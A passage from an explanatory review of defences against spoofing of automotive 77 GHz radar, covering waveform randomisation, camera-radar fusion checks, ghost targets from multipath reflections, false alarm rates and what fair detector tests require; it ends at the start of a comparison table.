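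Toker and Alsweiss describe a signal with the wrong sweep direction as a false target at a negative distance. Strictly speaking, mixing two signals that sweep in opposite directions gives a tone that changes frequency rapidly, so its energy spreads out, but some of that energy falls at negative distances, where no real echo should appear. The detector averages the power there for each chirp, takes the highest of the 128 averages, and raises an alarm if it is more than twice the noise power.

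The detector was tested on recordings from real 77 GHz radars. Separate recordings captured the noise alone, echoes from moving cars and pedestrians, and the signal from a second radar while the first radar's transmitter was off. These were added together on a computer so that the strength of the noise and the attack could be varied. The detector raised an alarm once the second radar's signal was about as strong as the noise. The test shows how the detector handles real radar signals, but the radar was never attacked while transmitting its own random pattern.

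Without an attack, the score stayed below the threshold in all 1,000 frames of one recording, and Toker and Alsweiss couldn't produce a false alarm with several other recordings. They fitted a bell curve with an average of 1.23 and a standard deviation of 0.14 to the scores, and estimated a false alarm rate well below one in a million. The estimate assumes the curve is accurate 5.5 standard deviations from the average, far beyond anything they measured. On their own, 1,000 frames without a false alarm are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. At 25 frames a second, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean a false alarm about every 13 seconds.

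In one of the attack scenarios, the second radar transmitted successive chirps, much as the radar on a neighbouring car would, so another car's radar could also trigger an alarm in normal driving. An alarm shows that some of the received energy isn't an echo of the radar's own transmission, but not that anyone intended to spoof the radar. The same is true of energy received during a pause in transmission.

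Changing the sweep direction needs new software but no new radio hardware, and every chirp still contributes to the measurement. Toker and Alsweiss subtract the negative side of the map from the positive side to limit the effect of attacks too weak to trigger the alarm. They found that after this subtraction, an attack just below the alarm threshold did about as much damage as ordinary noise.

### Random phase and start frequency

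Sun and colleagues proposed a randomised transmission alongside their fingerprinting defence. In one version, each chirp starts at a random phase. A real echo has the same starting phase as the outgoing chirp, so the random phase cancels when the radar mixes the two. If a false signal lacks the right phase, the random phase doesn't cancel, and the mixed signal's phase jumps from one chirp to the next.

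These jumps disrupt the second Fourier transform, which relies on a steady phase shift. For a real echo, N chirps add in step to give a peak with power proportional to N². With random phases, the average power in each speed cell is proportional only to N, so in a frame of 128 chirps it is 128 times lower than the peak would have been. When Sun and colleagues tried this with a constant-phase attacking signal, the false object appeared as a smear without a distinct peak.

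Their other version randomises the frequency at which each chirp starts. On their radar, a false signal that starts 2 MHz away from the radar's chirp appears 30 m from the intended position. Because the error changes with each chirp, the false signals don't form a stable object. Sun and colleagues report that the attack had no meaningful effect on the radar.

Real echoes keep the right beat frequency, but their phase also depends on the start frequency. For an object 30 m away, changing the start frequency by 2 MHz shifts the phase by 0.4 of a cycle, or 144 degrees, which would distort the speed measurement if uncorrected. The radar can correct the shift using its record of the start frequency, but the correction is different at every distance.

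These experiments provide weaker evidence than the reported smear might suggest. Sun and colleagues give no detection rate, false alarm rate or number of trials for the randomised transmission. They conclude that both of their defences detect spoofing "with very high accuracy", but the only accuracy figure they give is for the fingerprinting defence. To raise an alarm, the radar would also need a rule for telling a smear apart from interference and clutter. The scattered energy can still hide a weak echo at the same distance.

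Ordean and Garcia think randomisation could be effective against their own attacks, but they warn that it has drawbacks. Varying the bandwidth changes the range resolution. On the radar that Sun and colleagues used, halving the bandwidth from 300 to 150 MHz would change the resolution from 0.5 m to 1 m. Varying the duration of the chirps affects how recent the measurements are. Random phase avoids both problems, but Ordean and Garcia found that phase variations in a false signal disturb the measured speed and direction. They think random phase would work only with additional filtering, which makes the radar more complex.

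### Shuffling the pieces of a chirp

Frequency hopping randomises the signal within a single chirp. In *BlueFMCW* (Moon, Park and Kim, 2020), the radar cuts the chirp into 32 pieces and transmits them in random order.

All the pieces have the same slope, so a real object produces the same beat frequency in each one. A false signal that sweeps steadily from bottom to top produces a beat frequency that jumps from piece to piece, and its energy scatters across the distance scale. A radar could detect this from the separate pieces, but each covers only 1/32 of the bandwidth, so the range resolution would be 32 times coarser.

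Moon and colleagues recover the full resolution by putting the received pieces back in order of frequency before calculating the distances. The order matters because the phase of a real echo at the start of piece k is

φₖ = 2π(fₖτ − Sτ²/2)

where fₖ is the starting frequency of the piece, τ the echo's delay and S the slope. In the original order, the phase at the end of one piece matches the phase at the start of the next, so the pieces join into one continuous tone. In the order of transmission, the joins have sudden jumps, which create spurious peaks around real objects.

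Moon and colleagues simulated a stationary object 25 m away and between one and ten interfering radars, with 100 runs for each number of radars. On an ordinary radar, the object's peak was typically only about 1.6 times as powerful as the strongest false peak. With BlueFMCW, it was 75 to 80 times as powerful, whether the other radars used ordinary chirps or their own shuffled ones. The method therefore also helps against accidental interference, which would only set off the alarm in the designs based on pauses or sweep direction. They report no detection rate because BlueFMCW suppresses false objects but does not flag attacks.

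The scattered energy raises the noise floor, and the overall loss of signal quality was almost the same as on an ordinary radar. Moon and colleagues reasonably consider extra noise less serious than a false object, though it could hide a pedestrian with a faint echo. The benefit also depends on the settings. With a poorly chosen slope, the false signal could land on only two beat frequencies instead of 131, and the typical advantage shrank by a factor of five.

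These results come from a computer simulation with a single, stationary object, so they don't show how well the method measures speed. The simulated chirp also covered about 5.1 GHz, slightly more than the whole band from 76 to 81 GHz. A real transmitter would have to jump to a new frequency every 6.4 microseconds and settle almost immediately. Moon and colleagues planned to build the system in hardware to test whether it was feasible.

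### When a false signal carries the random choice

These checks assume that the false signal doesn't contain the radar's random choice. Vennam and colleagues point out that a signal derived from the radar's transmission can contain that choice, and so look like a genuine echo.

A mismatch is good evidence that a signal isn't an echo of the radar's transmission, but a match doesn't prove that the reported object is real. Toker and Alsweiss suggest combining their check with a detector that predicts the next measurement. A signal that carries the random choice would then also have to produce a believable sequence of distances and speeds.

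In *Frequency-shifted FMCW method against DRFM spoofing attacks*, Suna Yazar, Demir and Koç (2025) propose a frequency-shifted waveform to counter equipment that stores a radar's signal digitally and sends back altered copies. They present it as an improvement on earlier countermeasures and report that it works against such attacks.

*AttackDeceiver* (2026) addresses attackers who adapt to the radar's signal. Its radar interleaves signals with different phase shifts to create two independent virtual channels, each of which estimates an object's distance and speed. The estimates should agree for a real object, so a disagreement suggests spoofing. The waveform is also meant to mislead an adaptive attacker into producing a false object whose speed fluctuates unrealistically, which a model of expected vehicle motion could then detect.

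The team built a compact prototype from commercial radar kits, so this defence has been tested on hardware, unlike the simulated ones. In experiments, the prototype recognised more than 97.9 per cent of false objects and improved the ratio of signal to interference and noise by over 13.46 decibels, a factor of about 22. The paper's abstract doesn't state whether the attacks were adaptive, or how often the radar mistook a real object for a false one. The 97.9 per cent figure therefore supports the comparison between channels, but it doesn't show that the hardware works against adaptive attackers.

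## Comparing radar with other sensors

A false signal that carries the radar's random choice can pass every check on the radar's own transmission, but it does not appear in a camera image. If the radar reports a car 50 m ahead and the camera shows an empty road in good light, something is wrong. Detections from a camera, a lidar or a second radar can therefore be used to predict which objects the first radar should report, where they should be and how fast they should be moving. Comparing the radar's reports with these predictions can expose a false signal that the first radar's data alone would not, unless the attack also falsifies the other sensor.

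### Matching objects across sensors

Sensors take their measurements at different moments and from different places on the car, so the software first converts their lists of objects to a common time and a common set of coordinates. Small errors matter here. If an object approaches at 30 m/s, a timing error of 0.05 s displaces it by 1.5 m. The software then pairs each radar object with the nearest object from the other sensor, provided the two are close enough to be the same thing, and scores the difference between them. For distance, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, suggest

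e = |d₁ − d₂|/(σ₁ + σ₂ + ε)

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the camera and the radar, σ₁ and σ₂ are their uncertainties, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the camera places a car at 60 m with an uncertainty of 3 m, and the radar places it at 48 m with an uncertainty of 0.3 m. The score is 12/3.3, or about 3.6, which ordinary errors would seldom produce.

Speed is the quantity that radar measures best, but it is harder to check against an ordinary camera, because software has to infer it from successive images. If the camera's distance estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 m, a speed calculated from two estimates one second apart has a standard deviation of about 4.2 m/s. A radar speed that is wrong by 5 m/s would therefore be hard to distinguish from camera error.

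Lidar gives more precise positions than radar. *See Further Than CFAR* (2024) trains a radar detector on recordings from real traffic, using processed lidar data as the reference for what the radar should detect. The detector is meant to improve detection rather than security. A second radar measures speed directly and keeps working in fog, but it may pick up the same false signal or interference as the first. Agreement between two radars is therefore weaker evidence that a detection is real than agreement between a radar and a camera.

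*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses the camera image to check what the other sensors report. The software finds distinctive points in successive images, calculates where they are in space, and predicts where they should appear in the next image if the car's estimated movement is correct. If the average error in these predictions is large, the image conflicts with the estimated movement. The system also looks for objects that a sensor reports but the image doesn't show, and Xu and colleagues include false radar objects in this category. They tested the system in simulation, on recorded data and on a physical vehicle, and report that it detected all the kinds of spoofing they considered within 100 ms, without a graphics processor. Earlier camera-based checks took several hundred milliseconds.

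### Why fusion is not a consistency check

Sensor fusion merges measurements to perceive the scene better, while a consistency check asks whether the measurements could describe the same scene. The standard way to merge two distances is to weight each by the inverse of its squared uncertainty:

d = (d₁/σ₁² + d₂/σ₂²)/(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The camera puts the car at 60 m and the radar puts it at 48 m. Fusing the two distances gives 48.1 m, with a calculated uncertainty slightly below the radar's own 0.3 m. If the radar distance is false, fusion has passed it on almost unchanged and with slightly more confidence, despite the 12 m difference between the sensors. The formula assumes that both sensors are working normally, so it doesn't treat the difference as a warning. Checking whether each pair of distances agrees before merging them can prevent this.

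How easily the software can compare radar with another sensor depends on when it fuses their data. Early fusion combines raw or lightly processed data. Mid-level fusion combines features that neural networks have extracted separately from each sensor's data. Late fusion combines finished lists of objects, so the software has two separate lists to compare.

### A stopped car in fog

Suppose a car is driving through fog at 90 km/h when its radar reports a stopped car 100 m ahead, but its camera shows only grey. The two sensors would disagree in the same way whether the radar had detected a real car, a ghost target or a spoofed object.

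What a blank image is worth depends on how likely the camera was to detect a real car. Let P be that probability, and assume that the camera hardly ever reports a car where there is none. Then

odds that the car is real, after the blank image = odds before × (1 − P)

If 99 out of 100 radar reports of a stopped car are genuine, the odds that a given report is genuine are 99 to 1. On a clear day, the camera might detect 99 per cent of stopped cars at the reported distance, so an image showing no car lowers the odds to about 1 to 1. In fog, it might detect 5 per cent, so the same result lowers the odds only to about 94 to 1. Further images showing no car add little, because the fog that hid the car in the first image also hides it in the next.

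The comparison is therefore least useful where the car most needs its radar. Lidar doesn't solve the problem, since fog impairs it too.

Waiting for the camera to confirm a radar detection can be dangerous. If fog prevents the camera from detecting a stopped car until it is 40 m away, and the software needs half a second to recognise it and start braking, a car doing 90 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² will hit the stopped car at about 49 km/h. Slowing to 60 km/h before reaching the 40 m mark requires moderate braking, about 3 m/s², and leaves enough room to stop. But if the stopped car is fake, the attack has still made the real car slow down in fog, where the driver behind may not see it in time.

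Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement between sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. They suggest, but haven't tested, predicting the current scene from earlier ones, much as a residual test does, and distrusting the sensor whose readings differ more from the prediction. This could help if the radar had been tracking the stopped car for several seconds. It helps less when the object has only just appeared, as a real obstacle in fog often does.

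### False data in camera-radar fusion

Zhou and colleagues tested how well five published neural networks that fuse camera and radar input perform when one sensor supplies bad data. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to each part of the scene. The data came from nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from real roads.

The researchers altered the data from one sensor at a time. For the camera, they used seven kinds of blur and a distortion from an extra lens. For the radar, they changed the distances of detected points, removed points or added false ones. The table shows some of the most severe conditions. For the first two networks, it gives the change in mean average precision, which is higher when a network finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. For the other three, it gives the change in average distance error, where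 an increase is bad.

| Network | Camera: strong vertical blur | Radar: distances wrong by 200% | Radar: 70% of points removed | Radar: 50% extra false points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (precision) | −25% | −4% | −3% | −2% |
| CRN (precision) | −25% | −8% | −3% | −7% |
| RC-PDA (error) | +175% | +21% | +4% | +2% |
| Cam&mmWave (error) | +412% | +13% | +3% | +2% |
| DORN (error) | +333% | +17% | +2% | +1% |

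These are relative changes because most of the networks had different starting scores in the camera and radar tests. CRN's precision on unaltered data, for example, was 0.473 in one and 0.575 in the other. RC-PDA has two sets of blur results, and the table uses the set whose starting error is closer to that in the radar tests. Changes of one or two per cent probably mean little, since adding 10 per cent false points slightly improved both object detectors.

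The difference between the sensors is still far too large to be due to chance. Even the mildest vertical blur cut RADIANT's precision by 20 per cent and CRN's by 14 per cent, more than any of the radar disturbances did.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the way the networks use radar. Such a detector commonly proposes objects from the camera image first, keeps only the radar points that match them, and then gives less weight to low-confidence points. This filtering removes many false radar objects, but it could also remove the stopped car in fog, because the camera image yields no proposal for the radar points to match. The blur results also suggest that much of the networks' resistance to false radar data comes from relying so little on radar, since intact radar data did not make up for a poor image.

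The study is also a limited test of spoofing, because Zhou and colleagues altered recorded points and aimed to lower average performance rather than create a particular false car. A single convincing false car in the driving lane could make a vehicle brake but would hardly change a network's average precision.

### The case for and against fusion as a defence

The 2025 *SoK*, which covers 121 papers on sensor attacks, concludes that fusion is a significant obstacle to attacks on a single sensor. For example, an object that an attack removes from the lidar data may still appear in the camera image. The review also traces how radar signals that add or remove objects could lead to braking or a collision, but it assumes a vehicle that perceives objects by radar alone. The bad decisions that Sun and colleagues induced in driving software might not occur in a car that also uses a camera.

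But there is little evidence for this protection. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the review, researchers had tested only four against fusion. The other 55 may fail against it, but nobody has shown this. According to the review, fusion does not guarantee protection, and attacks designed with fusion in mind can still bias the result.

Khan, Islam and Hasan are more sceptical in their 2026 review, which has the same short title, *SoK*. Of the 48 studies it covers, 16 propose fusion as a defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question. The 16 include studies by Komissarov and Wool and by Hunt and colleagues. Khan, Islam and Hasan blame a common assumption that fusion must be secure because it is redundant. They found only seven studies of attacks on fusion systems, only one of which involved radar.

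Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, provide direct evidence that misleading one sensor can be enough to mislead a fusion system, though they tested cameras and lidar rather than radar. They altered only what the camera recorded and left the lidar data correct, although lidar is normally the more important of the two for locating objects. They tested six fusion networks and one camera-only network. When the alteration was on a particular object, the average detection score for that object fell from 0.728 to 0.156. In two of the fusion networks, an alteration to the background also hid other objects nearby, and mean average precision fell from 0.824 to 0.353.

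These networks merged data or features before deciding what objects were present, so false camera features could corrupt the combined result. The experiment provides less evidence about late fusion, in which lidar would have produced its own list of objects.

Combining radar with other sensors makes radar spoofing much harder when another sensor has a clear view of the reported object and the software gives that sensor enough weight. With a good camera, both conditions hold for a false car on an open road in daylight. They may not hold for a false speed assigned to a real car, because cameras measure speed poorly, and they do not hold for a false car in fog. The number of sensors is therefore a poor guide to protection unless one also knows which sensor determines each decision.

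### Rejecting the most surprising sensor

If a car knew which sensor to distrust, it could ignore that sensor and carry on with the others. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, choose sensors by a world model's surprise, which they calculate as

KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)]

Here h summarises the past, p(z | h) is the model's prediction of the current state z, and q(z | h, x) is its estimate after receiving the sensor data x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ. It is zero if the new data leave the prediction unchanged.

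When surprise is unusually high, the system looks for the set of sensors that gives the lowest surprise and uses only that set. Each extra sensor doubles the number of possible sets, so the researchers devised a faster search, which performed about as well as trying them all. They also left out sensors at random during training so that a missing sensor would not itself raise the surprise.

Tests of the method in the driving simulator CARLA covered three tasks: obeying a stop sign, turning right and driving on a four-lane road. Up to five sensors supplied data corrupted by disturbances such as noise, glare, jitter and delay. As more sensors failed, the ordinary model's score often fell to zero or below, while the score of the version that rejected sensors declined only mildly. Delayed data harmed every method.

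This is evidence about sensor corruption, not radar spoofing. The sensors did not include radar, nobody was trying to deceive the model, and at least one sensor always worked. Some of the "sensors" were overhead views drawn by the simulator, which a real car doesn't have.

A spoofed car may behave just as the model predicts, whereas glare looks unlike any normal scene. In a test by Bhosikar and colleagues, measuring surprise failed to detect around half of the consistently false image sequences. Rejecting a correct sensor is just as worrying. A stopped car in fog is surprising, so a system that selects the set of sensors with the least surprising readings might reject the radar when only the radar is right.

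### Messages from other vehicles

A stopped car could confirm its presence by sending a radio message, which fog wouldn't block. Ships already do this through the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts a vessel's identity, position and size. In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) compared AIS messages with radar and camera data from an uncrewed vessel off Plymouth.

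Their system gives each detected contact a confidence between 0 and 1, then applies three checks. It looks for a matching contact from another source, compares the positions, and compares details such as size. A message reporting an oil tanker fails the last check if the radar echo is only as large as a buoy's. Each check raises or lowers the confidence by a fixed amount.

The researchers added false AIS and radar contacts to recorded scenes, using 100 scenes for each number of contacts. The correct confidence for a false contact is 0, so the average squared error shows how far the system was fooled:

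| False contacts per scene | Error without checks | Error with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The checks completely rejected a lone false contact. With three, the error was 0.51, which corresponds to a typical confidence of about 0.7, so the system still largely accepted them as real. The error was far higher with three or five false contacts than with one, although Walter and colleagues argue that extra contacts give the checks more information. It is more likely that some false contacts confirmed each other. The results also combine false radar contacts with false messages, so they don't show how well the system would detect radar spoofing alone. On 300 ordinary scenes, the checks reduced the error from 0.17 to 0.12, which suggests that they did not generally lower the system's confidence in real vessels.

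*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a similar check, which compares messages from other vehicles with a car's own sensor data. The check works only if an attacker can't falsify both, and the paper acknowledges that it fails if someone also interferes with the radar. The paper suggests two remedies. The first is hardware that proves nobody has altered a sensor's output. This would stop tampering inside the car, but a radar that accurately reports a false echo would still pass. The second, using sensors that don't share the same weaknesses, is more relevant to radio spoofing.

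## Changing conditions, false alarms and fair tests

All of these checks compare a measurement with a reference that engineers set in advance, such as a set of recordings, a noise level or the usual disagreement between two sensors. On the road, data can move away from that reference without any attack. This distribution shift can cause a detector that did well in development to fail.

A modest shift in anomaly scores can cause many more false alarms. Suppose that scores on open roads follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. If tunnels raise the mean to 2 without changing the spread, the same threshold gives a false alarm rate of 37 per cent in tunnels.

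### Why ordinary data keeps changing

A car's surroundings change faster than the other conditions that affect its radar. It can pass from open fields into a tunnel within a second, and the walls then reflect the radar's signal from every side. *On the Deployment and Noise Filtering of Vehicular Radar Application* (2018) notes that several earlier remedies for ghost targets don't guarantee good detection in tunnels. Liu's master's thesis on radar in harsh and enclosed places, *Robust 4D Millimeter-Wave Radar Perception in Adversarial Environments* (2026), lists dust, indirect reflections and metal surfaces among the things that alter the data.

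Weather affects radar less than it affects cameras, but rain still returns faint echoes, and water or ice on the radar's cover weakens the echoes from everything else. The review *Towards Deep Radar Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that many methods combining radar with other sensors have had little testing in bad weather, despite radar's reputation as an all-weather sensor. It also found few studies of how well neural networks for radar generalise. The behaviour of the electronics also changes, more slowly, as the radar warms up.

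Interference from other cars' radars increasingly changes the conditions in which a detector operates. In *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars*, Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues (2026) simulated traffic in which every vehicle has an FMCW radar and found a high risk of malfunction in dense traffic. A detector built on today's recordings may therefore encounter much more interference on the same roads a few years later.

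The car itself also changes. A garage may replace the radar or refit the bumper at a slightly different angle, and a software update can alter the radar's output. Some remedies for interference also make the radar less predictable. *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies to Counteract Large-Scale FMCW Automotive Radar* (2026) examines two strategies in which the radar changes its operating frequency when it measures interference or when its chirps repeatedly collide with others. Its ordinary transmissions would then depend on the traffic around it.

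### Ghost targets

Ghost targets are the hardest of these changes to handle, because they are false detections without an attacker. At a wavelength of about 4 mm, many surfaces that look rough act as mirrors. Suppose a car is 30 m straight ahead and a guard rail runs parallel to the road, 4 m to the right. The car's mirror image is 8 m to the right, about 31 m from the radar. A signal can travel directly to the car and return by way of the rail, a round trip of about 61 m. The radar then reports an object 30.5 m away and 15 degrees to the right, beyond the rail, where there may be nothing.

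If the real car approaches at 5 m/s, this ghost approaches at about 4.9 m/s. The changing distance and the phase shift both give that speed, because the signal's path really is getting shorter.

Griebel, Authaler and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection in Radar Data Using PointNets*, looked for such detections in ordinary traffic. They drove a test car through Ulm for about three and a half minutes, on a route with a roundabout and several intersections. The car had three 77 GHz radars of the same model, each reporting around 200 points per measurement. They labelled the points by hand with the help of camera images, and counted a point as anomalous if it had a significant speed that no visible moving object could account for.

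Only about 2 per cent of the points were anomalous, but about 75 per cent of the measurements contained at least one. Some of the anomalies had nearly the same distance and speed as a real car and differed mainly in direction. Griebel and colleagues suspect that errors in the radar's direction measurement caused these anomalies and that indirect reflections caused others, but they could not look inside the sensor to check.

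A neural network was trained on data from the centre radar and tested on all three. Its performance was measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged points that are anomalous with the share of anomalous points that the network flags. The best version scored 84.8 per cent on the centre radar, 82.2 per cent on the right and 76.0 per cent on the left. On the two side radars, it scored 81.6 per cent away from intersections but 63.6 per cent at them.

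These differences are large for radars of the same model on the same car during a single drive. The left radar pointed slightly towards oncoming traffic, which may have given it more of the difficult cases. The car moved slowly at intersections, and its speed affected what the anomalies looked like. Slow driving was also rare in the training data.

Chamseddine, Rambach and colleagues (2021), in *Ghost Target Detection in 3D Radar Data*, used 9,321 frames from five drives covering city streets, highways, open roads and tunnels. Their radar also measured height and reported about 1,000 points per frame, too many to label by hand, so they used lidar to label them automatically. A radar point counted as real if the lidar detected a surface in the same direction and within a metre of the same depth, and as a ghost otherwise. The automatic labels were 93 per cent accurate on a selection of frames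 that the researchers also labelled by hand.

On drives left out of its training, the best network had an F1 score of 73.9 per cent for ghosts. This means that 59 per cent of the points marked as ghosts by either the network or the lidar were marked by both. Some of the mismatches must come from wrong labels. Giving the network the car's own speed and turn rate brought the biggest improvement, which fits what Griebel and colleagues found at intersections.

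For *The Radar Ghost Dataset*, Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues (2021) chose places where ghosts were likely. They parked a car near walls, a guard rail and other reflecting surfaces and recorded a pedestrian or cyclist moving away and coming back. The 111 hand-labelled recordings total 71 minutes and contain about 100,000 ghost points. They tested their networks only on scenarios absent from the training data. A network for separating real objects from ghosts scored 91.4 per cent for the objects and 72.8 per cent for the ghosts.

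In the experiment by Kraus and colleagues, ghosts caused between 36 and 59 per cent of the false detections made by object detectors trained without ghost labels, depending on the method. The share would probably be lower in average traffic, but tunnels and streets lined with parked cars resemble the scenes in the experiment.

Deleting every indirect reflection isn't a good answer either, because signals bouncing along the road surface can reveal a car hidden behind another one, as Kraus and colleagues point out. Besides adding extra points, indirect paths can corrupt the direct echoes of real objects and make their measured direction less accurate, according to *Detection of Ghost Targets for Automotive Radar in the Presence of Multipath* (2023).

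A more recent approach uses geometry instead of labelled examples. A direct echo leaves and returns at the same angle, but in the guard-rail case the signal leaves the radar straight ahead and returns from 15 degrees to the right. In *Target Induced Angle Grid Regularized Estimation for Ghost Identification in Automotive Radar*, Kweon and Monga (2026) use several transmitting and receiving antennas to estimate both angles for each signal. Their method, TIGRE, also assumes that one of a ghost's two angles matches the direction of a real object. In simulations with one real object and two ghosts, TIGRE's average squared error was 0.59, compared with 4.58 for an earlier method.

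TIGRE took between 1.2 and 2.1 seconds per estimate, far too slow for a moving car, though faster hardware and software might help. A more basic difficulty is that a signal can bounce off the same rail on the way out and back, so that it leaves and returns at the same angle, like a direct echo. Kweon and Monga leave out such paths because longer routes weaken the signal. But in the recordings by Kraus and colleagues, these reflections make up about 36 per cent of the ghost points in the three main categories.

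### Telling a ghost from an attack

The studies by Griebel and by Chamseddine would have labelled a spoofed car as a ghost, because their labels depend on whether another sensor confirms the radar, not on the cause of a mismatch. SecForCARs, the project behind the Ulm study, uses "ghost target" for false objects caused by either attacks or reflections. Grouping them makes sense if the aim is to remove bad points early, but a network trained this way can't identify whether the car is under attack.

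Randomising the radar's transmission can partly separate ghosts from false signals. A ghost is an echo of that transmission, so it has the same random phase or sweep direction and should pass a check for it, while a false signal prepared without it should fail. The separation is only partial because signals from another car's radar would also fail, and a false signal with the right phase or sweep direction would pass.

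Geometry can also explain some anomalies. Kraus and colleagues built a tool that calculates where ghosts should appear from the positions of the radar, the real object and the wall. They used it to help people label recordings and didn't try it on attacks. On a real road, an anomaly that the known surfaces don't explain might still come from a surface the car hasn't mapped.

### From false alarm rates to false alarms

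Researchers usually give a false alarm rate per measurement, but drivers care about the number of false alarms per hour. At 20 frames a second, a radar produces 72,000 frames an hour. A false alarm rate of 1 per cent means 720 false alarms an hour, or one every five seconds.

Engineers can reduce the number of false alarms by requiring three suspicious frames in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of three together is 0.01³, or one in a million. That gives about 0.07 false alarms an hour, or one every 14 hours. The requirement adds only a tenth of a second of delay.

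In a tunnel, however, the errors aren't independent, because the walls that made one frame look suspicious are still there in the next. Suppose 1 per cent of frames still wrongly look suspicious, but each one has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. The 720 suspicious frames an hour then form about 72 runs, 81 per cent of which last at least three frames. The rule now gives about 58 false alarms an hour, roughly 800 times as many as it would if the errors were independent. Interference can also persist from frame to frame, and Bazzi and colleagues included this correlation in their model.

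Even a very good detector faces a further problem, which is that attacks are rare. Suppose it gives one false alarm per 100 hours and catches every attack, and that a car meets one attack per 100,000 hours. The attack figure is invented, since nobody has documented a malicious attack on a public road, but it may well be too high. Over 100,000 hours, the car has 1,000 false alarms and one genuine one. In general, the share of alarms that are genuine is

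da/(da + f)

where d is the detection rate, a is the number of attacks per hour and f is the number of false alarms per hour. Here the share is about 0.1 per cent. Raising the detection rate barely changes it, because d can't exceed 1. For half of the alarms to be genuine, false alarms would have to be as rare as attacks, at one per 100,000 hours.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to train on more varied conditions. In the *IriSig-Spoof* experiment, adding a third indoor setting restored performance outdoors. Liu found a similar benefit for ordinary detection: fine-tuning a network on recordings from the intended indoor setting made it substantially better at finding pedestrians. The drawbacks are that engineers must collect more data and that the detector becomes more likely to accept a false signal, as it does when they add harmless oddities to its training.

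Engineers can also use a separate threshold for each setting. In the example at the start of this section, a threshold of 4.33 would return the false alarm rate in tunnels to 1 per cent. Suppose that attacked measurements score 4 on average in both settings, with the same spread as ordinary data. If the car used 4.33 everywhere, it would catch only 37 per cent of them. If it used 2.33 on open roads instead, it would catch 95 per cent there, and the rate in tunnels would stay at 37 per cent.

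Separate thresholds therefore confine the weakness to tunnels but don't remove it. The software also has to recognise the setting correctly. It could use a map and a satellite position to work out that the car is in a tunnel, but satellite navigation can also be spoofed. Each setting needs its own attack-free recordings, including combinations such as a wet tunnel in heavy traffic.

Slow updating suits changes that take hours or months, such as warming electronics or an ageing sensor. The detector keeps adjusting its model of normal data, as the Wi-Fi filters of Roth and Sezgin do. Slow updating helps little at a tunnel entrance, where the data changes within a few frames. Updating fast enough to follow that change would also make the detector adapt to most attacks.

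A detector that keeps updating its model, even slowly, can learn to treat a persistent attack as normal. If it learns only from measurements that raise no alarm, it may never adapt to a harmless permanent change, such as a new bumper. Manufacturers could instead collect recordings, inspect them and release a tested update, which is safer but leaves the car with an outdated model until the update arrives.

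The last remedy is to respond in proportion to the evidence. If p is the probability that an alarm is genuine, a response is worthwhile when

pL > (1 − p)C

where L is the harm it prevents in an attack and C is the harm it does after a false alarm. With one genuine alarm in about 1,000, L has to be at least 1,000 times C. Leaving a slightly longer gap to the car ahead could meet that condition. Emergency braking on a busy motorway almost certainly wouldn't. Someone who drives 300 hours a year would experience about three needless emergency stops.

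Ignoring a suspicious object can be just as harmful as braking, since the object may be a real stopped car in fog. A graded system might first record the data and check the other sensors, then ease off the accelerator or ask the driver to take over, and brake hard only with stronger evidence. These intermediate steps take time, and there might not be enough of it in an emergency like the one Sun and colleagues tested. Repeated false alarms could also make a car slow and annoying enough for its owner to switch the system off.

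### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts with attack-free driving in places not used in the design. Splitting one drive at random into training and test frames isn't enough, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. Griebel and colleagues acknowledge that even their three radars gave correlated data, because all three recorded the same drive. Kraus and colleagues split their data by whole scenario, which is a much better check on whether a network has merely learned the surroundings.

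A fair test also needs many hours of driving. If a detector runs for N hours without a false alarm, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/N per hour, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that it gives no more than one false alarm per 100 hours therefore takes about 300 hours without any. The 71 minutes of driving that Kraus and colleagues labelled are less than half a per cent of that. The hours also have to come from many roads, seasons and vehicles, because 300 hours of the same commute would expose the detector to the same few unexpected situations.

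The test should also use attacks that played no part in the detector's development. Leaving them out of the training data doesn't guarantee this, because engineers may still have used them to choose the features or set the threshold. A stricter procedure would be to fix the design and then let a separate team choose the attacks.

Some of the attackers used to test a detector should know how it works. Attacks designed without that knowledge show only whether the detector catches careless spoofing. For informed attackers, the most useful result is how far they can falsify the scene before an alarm goes off. The water-plant study by Urbina and colleagues is a good model for reporting this for a car.

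A study should report detection delay separately, measured from the first false signal to the alarm. The average delay can be short even if some alarms come late, so the study should also report how many alarms come before the driving software acts on the false signals.

Finally, researchers should count false alarms per hour of driving, because a score for each point or cell can mislead. *A Deep Automotive Radar Detector using the RaDelft Dataset* (2024), which deals with ordinary object detection, describes how a calibration error of a few centimetres can drastically lower the detection rate and raise false alarms when each tiny cell counts separately. Slightly overestimating a car's size also produces many false cells, though these may matter less than one isolated ghost. For spoofing, a continuous run of suspicious frames should count as one alarm, reported with its duration.

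### How the published detectors compare

The table sets these requirements against published tests. The last three rows concern ghost targets, so their data contains no attacks.

| Detector | Ordinary data from unseen places | Attacks in the test | Informed attackers | Detection delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, fingerprinting | None reported | 3,000 attacked signals, absent from training | None reported | None reported | None reported |
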